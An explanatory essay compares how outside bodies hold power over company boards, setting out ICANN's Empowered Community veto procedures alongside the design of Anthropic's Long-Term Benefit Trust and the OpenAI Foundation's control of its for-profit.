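# Outside Powers over Company Boards: ICANN's Empowered Community, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the OpenAI Foundation

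## How outside bodies can hold power over a company's board

In corporate governance, an outside body holds powers over a company's board but belongs to neither the company's management nor its ordinary investors. Such bodies are uncommon because company law normally leaves the choice of directors to shareholders. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names, answers to the Empowered Community, an association of five groups with a stake in how the internet runs. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) elect most of the directors. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation (the Foundation), that appoints all of its directors. Each arrangement is meant to keep the organisation to its purpose when that purpose conflicts with its financial interest, though people disagree about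 whether any of them would do so.

### What a board does and whom it answers to

A board of directors chooses and oversees a company's chief executive and makes its largest decisions. The executives hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as are OpenAI's for-profit company and most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board directs the company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise, so a charter can give some of the board's authority to others.

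Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 account of why it wanted a different arrangement, points out that stockholders have several kinds of influence over directors that the general public lacks. Stockholders elect and remove directors, only stockholders can sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock.

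Directors face the most legal pressure to favour stockholders when a company sells control of itself. Under Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary company must then seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the Twitter directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum.

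### How an outsider gets power over a board

A company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, is its founding document and outranks the bylaws, the internal rules on matters such as elections and meetings. An outsider can hold rights under either document, but those rights are secure only if others can't amend them away. A board that can rewrite the bylaws by itself can remove any rights they give an outsider. ICANN dealt with this by marking some of its rules as Fundamental Bylaws, which the board cannot change without the Empowered Community's approval. California law also lets a nonprofit without members name a "designator", a body with the right to appoint and remove directors. The Empowered Community is ICANN's sole designator.

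A company with stockholders can give an outside body power over its board through its shares. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* provisions allow classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights, so long as the terms appear in the charter or in a board resolution that the charter authorises. A charter can also give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Stock can therefore carry voting power without any claim on profits, as Anthropic's Class T stock does. Its holder elects a majority of the company's board.

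An individual who held the special shares might sell them, die or change sides, so a company can place them in a trust instead. Trustees hold property under binding instructions, usually for named beneficiaries, but Delaware also recognises the "purpose trust", which trustees manage for a stated aim instead. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe how they used this form as Anthropic's outside counsel. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees then choose their successors. OpenAI instead gave the power over its board to a nonprofit parent, which, unlike Anthropic's trust, also owns a very large financial stake in the company it controls.

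The power to choose directors is broad but indirect. Once in office, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, no matter who chose them. A trustee who thinks a product is unsafe cannot order the board to withdraw it, and can only help to replace the directors or rely on the directors knowing they could be replaced.

An *enumerated power* is a written power over a named kind of decision, such as the power to reject a budget. The holder can block that decision without removing any directors, but has no say over decisions that aren't listed. The Empowered Community has a list of such powers. NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community* lists nine. (The NRO, or Number Resource Organization, acts for the five regional registries that hand out internet addresses.) The list includes appointing and removing directors, so one body can combine the two approaches.

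### What a public benefit corporation may do, and need not do

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

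Directors of a PBC have real freedom to put other goals ahead of the share price, and a court ruling in July 2026 supported this. A board committee at MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education, had approved a financing that would raise two existing investors' stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, claiming that the committee had not looked properly for a better deal. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) explains that he held that getting stockholders the best value is not the sole aim of a PBC's directors, even in a sale of control. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) wrote that such directors "can and must balance" the competing interests.

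The "must" is weaker than it sounds. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, directors satisfy their duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Cook read that last phrase as ruling out only corporate waste, which roughly means giving the company's assets away for nothing. The statute assigns no weights to the three interests, so it protects a board whether it delays a profitable product for the public's sake or releases it after briefly considering the public's interest.

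The public does not acquire a legal claim either. The statute expressly provides that directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit, and only stockholders above a minimum holding can sue over how the board balances that benefit against other interests. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but its own board chooses the objectives and standards for the report. The MPower plaintiffs were complaining about money, so Cook did not need to decide what happens to a board that neglects its public purpose.

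Anthropic reached much the same view of the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2023. It wrote that PBC status allowed its directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to anyone who would insist that they do so, and it gave this as its reason for adding the Trust.

There is little experience with PBCs of this size. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. The established ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva Systems, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

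### Mission locks and credible powers

A *mission lock* is a legal arrangement meant to stop a company from abandoning its stated purpose in pursuit of profit. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone is a weak mission lock, because ordinary stockholders still elect the board and the PBC statute requires no special majority to give up the status. Giving an outside body power over the board is meant to be a stronger one, because it changes who can dismiss directors or block their actions.

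Whether an outside power restrains a board depends on more than the legal text. A *credible power* is one that the board expects to be used, and to take effect, even when that harms the company or the holder. Suppose that trustees can replace directors who release a dangerous product. This power will not restrain the directors if they believe that the trustees would back down once the share price fell and senior staff threatened to leave, or that stockholders would respond by stripping the trustees of their role.

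This makes the record hard to interpret. A power might go unused because the board expects a veto and avoids provoking one, or because nobody dares to use it. Using the power when little is at stake doesn't settle which is true either. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in the report ABC News carried, that the real test for Anthropic comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

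### Three organisations and the money around them

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California nonprofit founded in 1998. For its first eighteen years it ran the internet's central naming and numbering functions under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The government could in principle have given the contract to someone else, and many participants regarded this as the last check on ICANN's board. In 2014 the department announced that it intended to end its oversight role, and it let the contract expire on 1 October 2016. By then ICANN had rewritten its bylaws to create the Empowered Community, so that the board would still face a check without the government contract.

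ICANN has no investors and gets most of its money from its customers. Its revenue in the year to June 2026 was $174.4 million, according to Domain Brief's *ICANN nimmt mehr ein und gibt für das gTLD-Programm 39 Millionen Dollar*. About 95 percent came from registries, which run domain endings such as .com, and registrars, which sell names to the public. One registry and one registrar together supplied 38 percent. Registries and registrars also have seats in one of the five groups that make up the Empowered Community, so some of the people overseeing ICANN work for the companies that fund it.

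Applications for new domain endings have recently brought ICANN much larger sums. ICANN charges $227,000 to evaluate each one, and its *Application Statistics* (2026) show 1,615 applications from 481 applicants in the current round. Domain Brief's *Die Bewerbungsgebühren lassen ICANNs Mittel auf 890 Millionen Dollar steigen* reports that the programme's fund grew from $15.3 million at the end of June 2026 to $359.9 million at the end of September, bringing ICANN's total funds to $890 million.

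That is about twice a normal year's revenue, but ICANN carries nearly all of it as a liability because it still has to do the work. Guillon (2026), in *ICANN*, reported in December that it also expects to return about $24,000 for each full-fee application, and CircleID's *ICANN to Refund About $24,000 per Full-Fee New gTLD Application* puts the possible total near $38 million. ICANN's dependence on a few large payers looks like the more lasting pressure.

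A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to do safety research on the most advanced AI models while also selling them. It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing American companies make before selling shares to the public, described its governance as "novel". The Trust elects the majority of the board through Class T stock. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which has votes on a few limited questions. None of the three classes carries economic rights.

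Large sums are at stake at Anthropic, which had raised $141 billion before its listing and had $131 billion of it on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and the shares traded well above that price on the first day.

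The company's spending commitments work against this. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue. If the board held back a model for safety reasons, it would also hold back income the company needs to pay for them.

Employees feel the pressure too, since many hold ordinary shares as well as Class E votes and lose money when the share price falls. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which may weaken the incentive for them.

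OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the business into OpenAI Group PBC, controlled by the nonprofit, which was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to health and to protection against AI's risks.

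Taylor presented the stake as a strength because the nonprofit can give away more when the company does better. But the Foundation would also lose money by restraining the company, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Other investors and employees also hold shares in OpenAI, and a stock market listing would add many more owners. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) puts the company's valuation at $852 billion when it began that process in June 2026.

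ICANN has a decade of experience with an outside body that holds power over its board, far more than Anthropic or OpenAI Group in its present form. But ICANN is a nonprofit with no shareholders. When the Empowered Community considers rejecting a budget, there is no share price or employee stock that could fall, and no investor who could sue over lost profits. ICANN's history can therefore show whether separate groups manage to agree and act on their powers, but not whether those powers would withstand pressure from investors with money to lose.

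## The case for listed powers held by several groups: ICANN's Empowered Community

The people who take part in ICANN's work set up the Cross Community Working Group on Enhancing ICANN Accountability (CCWG-Accountability) to decide what would restrain ICANN's board once the US government's contract ended. According to ICANN, the first phase of this work, which ended in 2016, covered the changes needed before the government left. The main change was the Empowered Community.

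### Why the designers wanted powers they could enforce

ICANN's board already asked for comments on its budgets and on changes to its bylaws, but CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 02* (2016) points out that it did so voluntarily. CCWG-Accountability's *Community Powers*, a draft from August 2015, states that the board could ignore the comments on a budget even if every one of them opposed it.

The draft also explained that a board with this freedom could make spending commitments, which are hard to undo. The board could also change the make-up of the Nominating Committee, which picks half of the directors, and so influence who would succeed it.

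CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016), part of the group's final report, explains why the group wanted legal force. With the government gone, it wanted a method that would work "including in situations where the ICANN Board may object to the results". A stronger right to be consulted would not have been enough, because a board that objects can listen and then carry on.

### Why a designator and not a member

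The obvious way to give someone legal power over a California nonprofit is to make them a member, roughly the equivalent of a shareholder. The group's first draft, released for comment in May 2015, would have made the existing community groups members of ICANN. Commenters doubted that all of these groups could take part fully. The second draft instead proposed a single member that would act for all of them.

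Under California law, members have some powers that they cannot waive, including the power to dissolve the corporation. Commenters worried that no bylaw could adequately constrain these powers and that the powers would have consequences nobody had planned for.

A designator has far fewer rights, because the law leaves any power beyond appointing and removing directors to the bylaws. The group's lawyers at first doubted that a designator could meet all of the group's goals, according to ICANNWiki's *CCWG-Accountability Work Stream 1*. But the board was willing to consider a sole designator, and ICANNWiki records that the group adopted one in its third draft on 30 November 2015. By the final report, the lawyers advised that a sole designator could meet the group's requirements with little change to ICANN's structure.

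This choice meant that the group had to write nearly every power into the bylaws itself. A member, for example, would have had a legal right to inspect ICANN's accounts, which a designator lacks. The group accepted the narrower legal rights for two main reasons. It made the new powers Fundamental Bylaws, so that the board could not remove them alone. And if the board ignored the Empowered Community's rejection of a budget, the Community could go to arbitration, or remove the directors and expect their replacements to comply.

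So the power over directors also supports every other power on the list. This is a reasonable compromise for an organisation that didn't want anyone to be able to dissolve it, but it means the final sanction for ignoring a fairly modest veto is very drastic.

### The five groups and their nine powers

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) name five Decisional Participants, all of which existed before the Empowered Community did:

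- The Address Supporting Organization (ASO) represents the regional internet address registries and their communities.
- The Country Code Names Supporting Organization (ccNSO) represents the managers of country endings such as .de.
- The Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO) makes policy for endings such as .com. Registries and registrars sit on it alongside business and noncommercial users.
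- The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC) speaks for individual internet users.
- The Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) consists of governments.

The Empowered Community that joins these groups has no staff, directors or property, and its address is ICANN's head office. Its only purpose is to use the powers that ICANN's bylaws and articles of incorporation give it, and anything it does outside those powers has no effect.

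Several of those powers concern the IANA functions, the technical work of keeping the internet's master lists of names and numbers. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) does this work. The Empowered Community can:

1. appoint and remove individual directors, other than ICANN's president
2. recall the entire board, again except the president
3. reject ICANN's annual budget, the separate IANA budget, and the five-year operating and strategic plans
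4. reject changes to standard bylaws
5. approve or refuse changes to Fundamental Bylaws and the articles of incorporation, and any sale of substantially all of ICANN's assets
6. reject certain decisions about how PTI is governed
7. make the board look again when it has turned down recommendations from reviews of the IANA naming functions
8. start a formal request for reconsideration, a mediation or an independent review
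9. enforce its other powers, including in court.

ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* (2017), a one-page guide, also lists nine powers, but it includes the rights to inspect records and demand an investigation instead of the enforcement power listed in the bylaws. The five groups hold those rights directly.

The first power is weaker than it sounds, because the Empowered Community must appoint everyone nominated to the board. Of ICANN's sixteen voting directors, the Nominating Committee nominates eight, the ASO, ccNSO and GNSO nominate two each, and At-Large nominates one. The president holds the last seat automatically. The governments in the GAC nominate nobody and have only a non-voting liaison on the board. The Community's role as appointer matters mainly because California law gives the appointer the power to remove directors.

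Most of the other powers are vetoes. The groups can block a bylaw change, but they can't rewrite it or propose their own. CCWG-Accountability intended this, and its *Annex 04* (2016) describes the power over standard bylaws as a means of telling the board that the community does not support a change.

### How many groups have to agree

Annex D of the bylaws sets a separate test for each kind of decision. The table gives the thresholds in the bylaws as amended in November 2023. The Fundamental Bylaw changes in the Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) concern oversight of the naming functions and don't affect these thresholds.

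| Decision | Groups needed to reach a community forum | Groups needed at the final decision | Objections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a budget, operating plan or strategic plan | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a PTI or IANA review decision | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reject a standard bylaw change | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Approve a Fundamental Bylaw change, a change to the articles or an asset sale | None; the forum is automatic | 3 | 1 |
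| Remove a director nominated by the Nominating Committee | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Remove a director nominated by the ASO, ccNSO, GNSO or At-Large | The nominating group alone | Three-quarters majority inside that group | Other groups can comment but have no vote |
| Recall the whole board except the president | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Start a community reconsideration request or independent review | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The limit on objections affects only decisions that need three supporters, where two objections are enough to defeat the other three groups. A budget rejection or a recall needs support from four of the five groups, which leaves only one to object, so the limit can never decide those votes.

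A group that misses the deadline counts as abstaining, which is neither support nor objection. But two abstentions are enough to prevent the Empowered Community from rejecting a budget, just as two objections would be.

When a board decision needs the groups' approval, a group that stays silent makes it harder to pass. A Fundamental Bylaw change needs active support from three groups and fails if two object. Two groups can therefore stop a Fundamental Bylaw change, while it takes three to stop a standard bylaw change and four to stop a budget. The three-group threshold applies to most of the rulebook, since a majority of the provisions are standard, according to ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025).

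CCWG-Accountability intended that no group could use or block a power by itself. The bylaws mostly achieve this. The clearest exception is that when one of the groups nominated a director, the other four have no vote on removing that director. Another exception is that when a bylaw change results solely from one supporting organisation's policy process, the groups cannot reject it unless that organisation agrees. This protects ICANN's policymaking, because groups that had lost the argument over a policy could otherwise use the veto to reopen it.

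Governments are a special case too. When the GAC gives the board advice by consensus, the board must try to find a solution acceptable to both. If the other groups then challenge how the board acted on that advice, the GAC can speak but not vote, and decisions that normally need four supporters need only three. Without this rule, which the working group called the "GAC carve-out", governments could advise the board to do something and then help block a challenge to that action. For a board recall, the rule applies only if an independent review panel has already found that the board broke ICANN's bylaws or articles in carrying out the advice.

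Directors can't do much to resist removal once the groups have decided on it. Before taking a seat, each director except the president signs a letter accepting that the Empowered Community can remove them at any time and for any reason. The letter includes a resignation that takes effect automatically if they are removed. If a director sues people who represented a group in the removal process, ICANN pays those representatives' legal costs, provided that they acted in good faith. The working group had in mind cases where a director claims that the written reasons for removal are libellous.

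If an attempt to remove an individual director reaches a community forum and then fails, the groups can't try to remove that director again during the same term.

### A rejection, step by step

Rejecting a budget, a plan or a standard bylaw change follows one timetable.

1. The board approves the decision, and ICANN's secretary notifies the five groups. ICANN (2026) sent a notice of this kind in May 2026 after the board changed Article 27 of the bylaws.
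2. Within 21 days, someone petitions one of the groups to reject the decision, and that group accepts the petition. Any individual may petition, subject to the group's own rules, but both steps have to fit into the same 21 days. If no group accepts a petition, the process ends.
3. The petitioning group then has seven more days to win the support of at least one other group. If it can't, the process ends there as well.
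4. ICANN holds a community forum within the next 21 days. Directors and staff are expected to attend and answer the complaint. The forum makes no decision, but if the groups behind the petition agree that the issue has been resolved, they can withdraw it.
5. Each group has another 21 days to support the rejection, object or abstain.
6. The groups' representatives count the responses and notify ICANN within 24 hours.

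The whole process takes about ten weeks, or longer if the petitioners want to hold the forum at ICANN's next public meeting. The bylaws don't allow that extension for budgets. If nobody petitions, a budget takes effect on the 28th day after the notice and a standard bylaw change on the 30th.

A petition against a budget or plan must also be based on a significant issue that someone raised during the public comment period, so groups can't save an objection until after the board votes. This rewards people who read draft budgets closely, but it leaves the groups without a remedy if they notice a problem late.

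### A hypothetical budget rejection

Suppose ICANN's draft budget includes money for several new regional offices, and many commenters call this a waste. The board approves the budget anyway and sends its notice on 15 May. The financial year begins on 1 July.

The ALAC accepts a petition by 5 June, and the ccNSO backs it by 12 June. The forum period runs until 3 July, and the groups then have until 24 July to decide. Suppose the ASO joins the ALAC and the ccNSO, the GNSO objects, and the governments in the GAC can't agree on a position in time. With three groups in favour of rejecting the budget, one against and one abstaining, the budget stands, although the same vote would have blocked a standard bylaw change.

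| Support | Object | Abstain | Budget | Standard bylaw change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Takes effect | Rejected |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Takes effect | Rejected |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Takes effect | Takes effect |
| 2 or fewer | Any | Any | Takes effect | Takes effect |

If the GAC had supported the petition, the budget would have been void from the start. The board would have had to consider the groups' reasons, draw up a new budget and put it through the same procedure. The groups could reject that one too, again with four votes. The bylaws don't include the higher threshold for a second veto that the 2015 draft proposed.

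In this example, the new financial year starts before the groups have decided. If ICANN has no budget in force on the first day of its financial year, the board must adopt a temporary *caretaker budget*, so ICANN would run on one from 1 July whether or not the rejection succeeded. Two groups alone can cause this if the board approves its budget late enough. For the whole process to finish before 1 July, the board would have to send its notice by about 21 April.

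The caretaker budget keeps ICANN running more or less as it is. ICANN's chief financial officer bases it on current operations, following principles in Annex E of the bylaws. It continues to pay for salaries, ordinary hiring, existing offices, suppliers and meetings already on the calendar. It also pays for the Empowered Community and complaints procedures, so ICANN can't respond to a rejection by defunding the groups responsible for it.

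The disputed spending stops, so in the example ICANN could not go ahead with the new offices or hire people to work in them. Annex E also normally excludes nonessential travel and new agreements with governments. The board can still pay for unforeseen expenses that are necessary to carry out ICANN's mission, meet its existing legal obligations or protect it from harm.

The IANA budget, which funds the internet's core records, is separate and has its own rejection process and caretaker rules, so a dispute over regional offices wouldn't affect it.

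Under the cruder rule in CCWG-Accountability's 2015 draft, ICANN would have kept spending at the previous year's level after a rejection. The final rule restricts the disputed item and mostly leaves the rest alone. This makes a rejection much less harmful, so the groups can consider one more easily. It also gives them less bargaining power, because a board that loses the vote can run ICANN almost normally while the dispute continues.

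### Why the representatives cannot use their own judgment

Each group sends one person, usually its chair, to the Empowered Community Administration. These five receive the notices, run the forums and certify the results. Under the bylaws, each representative acts "solely as directed" by the group that sent them, so the five do not weigh petitions and vote on them as a committee.

This is because the designers gave the power to the five groups, each of which must adopt its own procedures for handling petitions and deciding whether to support one. A representative who voted on personal conviction would replace the decision of, say, every country-code manager who had taken part in the ccNSO's process. Such a vote could also be challenged, because under the bylaws, acts of the Empowered Community that don't comply with them have no effect.

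Pressuring the representatives to prevent a rejection would achieve little, because they have no discretion. They also cannot be candidates for the board while they serve, which removes one obvious way of rewarding them.

The disadvantage is that nobody in the Empowered Community has the job of watching the board and acting when something goes wrong. A rejection happens only if someone petitions, a group takes up the petition, and several other groups then reach a position through their own procedures within weeks. By contrast, five trustees with their own votes could meet and decide in an afternoon.

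### Inspecting the books and demanding an investigation

To use these powers well, the groups need to know what ICANN is doing. The bylaws give them two rights to information, which they can use without going through the full escalation process.

Any one of the five groups can ask to inspect ICANN's accounting records and the minutes of its board and board committees. ICANN must provide them within 30 days, or as soon as is reasonably practicable. Only the five groups have this right. Members of the public can request documents under ICANN's general disclosure policy, which is separate.

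The right of inspection has tight limits. It covers records about ICANN's operations as a whole, but not the invoices and other source documents behind the accounts. ICANN can refuse requests for personnel files or legally privileged material. It can also refuse a request that "is motivated by a Decisional Participant's financial, commercial or political interests", or by those of its constituents. The working group based these limits on California's rules for members, which exclude commercial and political purposes and requests that amount to harassment.

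That last ground for refusal seems to pose a problem for groups made up of registries, registrars and governments, nearly all of which have a commercial or political interest in ICANN. ICANN first decides whether that ground applies. A group that disagrees can appeal to the ombudsman or the board, ask for reconsideration or start an independent review. It can also petition the other groups to begin a community review or even a recall of the board.

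Three of the five groups can together require an investigation. If their chairs certify in writing that there is a credible allegation of fraud or gross mismanagement of ICANN's resources, ICANN must hire an independent firm to investigate, even if the other two groups object. CCWG-Accountability credited the idea to ICANN's own board.

The firm reports to the board, which must consider the findings but need not follow them. ICANN publishes the report, although the board can redact privileged or confidential parts if it explains why in writing to the groups that asked for the investigation. The groups gain evidence they could use to persuade one another to reject a budget or remove a director.

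### The argument over high thresholds

The designers deliberately set high thresholds. In 2015 they proposed requiring 66 percent of the community's votes for a veto, to stop a small number of groups from abusing it. For a board recall they proposed 75 percent, which they called the highest figure that would still prevent any one group from blocking a recall. The final rules count groups instead of votes, so the figures don't compare exactly, but requiring four out of five groups to reject a budget is stricter than requiring 66 percent of the votes.

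One argument for high thresholds is that they protect stability. ICANN looks after systems that the whole internet depends on, and the US government had made their security and stability a condition of the handover. CCWG-Accountability expected a recall to be "extremely disruptive" and wanted it only as a last resort. A recall would remove fifteen of the sixteen directors at once and leave an interim board in charge for up to 120 days. The forum before a recall must therefore include a face-to-face meeting.

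This argument is strong for a recall but much weaker for a budget. The caretaker rules already protect ICANN's staff, contracts and technical work when a budget is rejected, so it is hard to see how requiring a fourth group would add stability.

The better argument for a high bar for vetoing budgets is that it helps prevent capture, meaning control by one faction for its own benefit. Registries and registrars are ICANN's main funders, so they have an interest in what it spends. If one or two groups could veto a budget, a well-organised industry might use the veto to cut funding for work it disliked, such as checking that registrars keep to their contracts. When a veto needs the support of four groups, the industry has to win over people with quite different interests.

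A high threshold makes the veto harder to capture, but it also makes it easier for a minority that likes what the board is doing to block the veto. If two groups benefit from a wasteful programme, they can save it by abstaining, without defending it in public.

The main objection is that all this makes the powers unlikely to be used. The groups have different members and concerns, so an issue that angers one may barely interest the rest. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* reports that an ALAC petition against a bylaw change failed in 2026 because no second group would support it, so it never reached the forum where the ALAC could have argued its case.

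The timetable adds to the difficulty, because groups of volunteers spread around the world have to consult their members and settle a position within a few weeks. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 02* (2015), a working draft, records that many people found the deadlines "too tight and aggressive". In response, CCWG-Accountability simplified the process and made a preliminary conference call optional, which freed some time for the other steps. The process was still complicated enough that in June 2016 ICANN had staff prepare a separate analysis of Annex D to work out what new procedures the GNSO might need (ICANN, 2016).

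The designers could reply that they never meant success to depend on the number of vetoes. They built the process to encourage agreement between the board and the community, and it gives the board a chance to settle at every stage. Directors who have to defend a budget line at a public forum may decide to drop it, but only if they think four groups might end up voting against them. A board that can count on two groups staying silent has much less reason to give way.

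## The case for independent trustees who choose the board: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A veto at ICANN needs several groups to agree, while Anthropic gave its outside power to at most five trustees, who can use their own judgment. They choose most of the directors rather than vetoing decisions from a set list. The case for this arrangement begins with the harm a company can do to people it never deals with.

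### Why Anthropic wanted a different kind of stockholder

In 2023 Anthropic based its argument for the Trust on externalities, which are the costs and benefits of a transaction for people outside it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect what they stand to gain or lose, but the general public has no contract with the company through which to do so. Anthropic expected AI to have far larger externalities, including national security risks and "fundamental threats to humanity", and thought that the law had not yet adapted to them.

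If the law made AI companies pay for all the harm they caused, even directors who cared only about profit would have a reason to prevent it. Without such a law, it matters more whom the directors answer to. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) still answer to stockholders, so Anthropic set out to create "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no financial interest.

The Trust removes only some of the pressure on directors to favour ordinary stockholders. It takes over the power to elect and remove most of the board. But other stockholders can still sue, and directors the trustees chose may still receive part of their pay in shares, which would lose value if the company held back a product.

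Anthropic's argument therefore depends on elections mattering more than lawsuits or pay. It is probably right about lawsuits, since Delaware law protects almost any decision by a public benefit corporation's directors about how to balance stockholders' interests against other interests, as long as the directors are informed and disinterested. Pay is harder to dismiss, because the prospect of losing money can influence directors even when they don't fear removal.

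Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions. For example, they would make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against attacks by national governments, before trying to be first to market. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy, where it saw little conflict between profit and the public good.

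Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the Trust, write that Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. This belief helps explain why Anthropic, when it created the Trust's stock, also created a board seat for investors from that funding round and later ones.

The same belief gives directors a reason to release a model whose safety is in doubt. If a company that falls behind loses its influence over safety as well as its revenue, then delay looks dangerous too. A trustee with no money at stake could accept this reasoning as easily as an investor could. Financial independence keeps greed from influencing the trustees' judgment, but it doesn't help if the trustees and the executives share a mistaken view of what safety requires.

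Anthropic let the trustees choose directors instead of giving them a list of vetoes like ICANN's. ICANN adopts a budget every year and amends its bylaws fairly often, so its designers knew which decisions they were worried about. Anthropic was preparing for events that had not happened yet, and a list written in 2023 would probably have missed some of them. Directors can deal with anything that comes before the board, but the trustees have to find directors who will act as they hope.

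### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Anthropic included an early version of the Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, in its first major investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic used the time before then to rework the design with outside lawyers. It then amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds.

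A purpose trust is a natural choice because "humanity" can't easily complain about neglectful trustees the way a named beneficiary could. The Trust's purpose matches the company's own. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests named in public benefit corporation law.

The trustees' purpose includes the stockholders' interests, so a trustee who pursued safety and ignored those interests altogether would be departing from it. Anthropic and some long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. The trustees' duties thus resemble the directors' duties, and the two groups differ mainly in who appoints them and what they stand to gain.

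The Trust has seats for five voting trustees. A separate administrative trustee, a trust institution based in Delaware, has a narrow role that keeps the arrangement under Delaware law.

Anthropic's board chose the first five voting trustees after a year-long search. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the company's final prospectus, reports that the trustees now choose new members by majority vote, after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew one another's terms without limit.

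In the 2023 design, the trustees also had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. The company could argue against a candidate but could not veto one.

Letting trustees choose their successors prevents investors from voting in friendlier ones. But it also means nobody outside the group can easily replace trustees who have become passive, and the people Anthropic first selected influenced every later choice. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate one another regularly. But a trustee who wants to confront the company must keep the support of colleagues who may prefer to avoid a fight, because they will decide within a year whether to reappoint that trustee.

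Four of the five trustee seats were filled when Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

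These trustees have reputations of their own, and none of them obviously needs Anthropic's favour. Mowshowitz objected that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, trustees judging whether a model was too dangerous would depend heavily on experts, and many of the people who know most about the model work for Anthropic.

### Growing into a majority

The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. Under the 2023 plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, regardless of the milestones. The board now has seven seats, and according to Zinner, the Trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

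Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. It regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It also suspected that a young company works best with few people to satisfy, and that outside checks become more valuable as the company's effects on society grow.

Both reasons are sensible for an untested design. In 2023 Anthropic said it was not yet ready to recommend the Trust as a model for others, and it let sufficiently large majorities of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. But because of the gradual start, the trustees reached a board majority only months before the listing and have had little practice using it.

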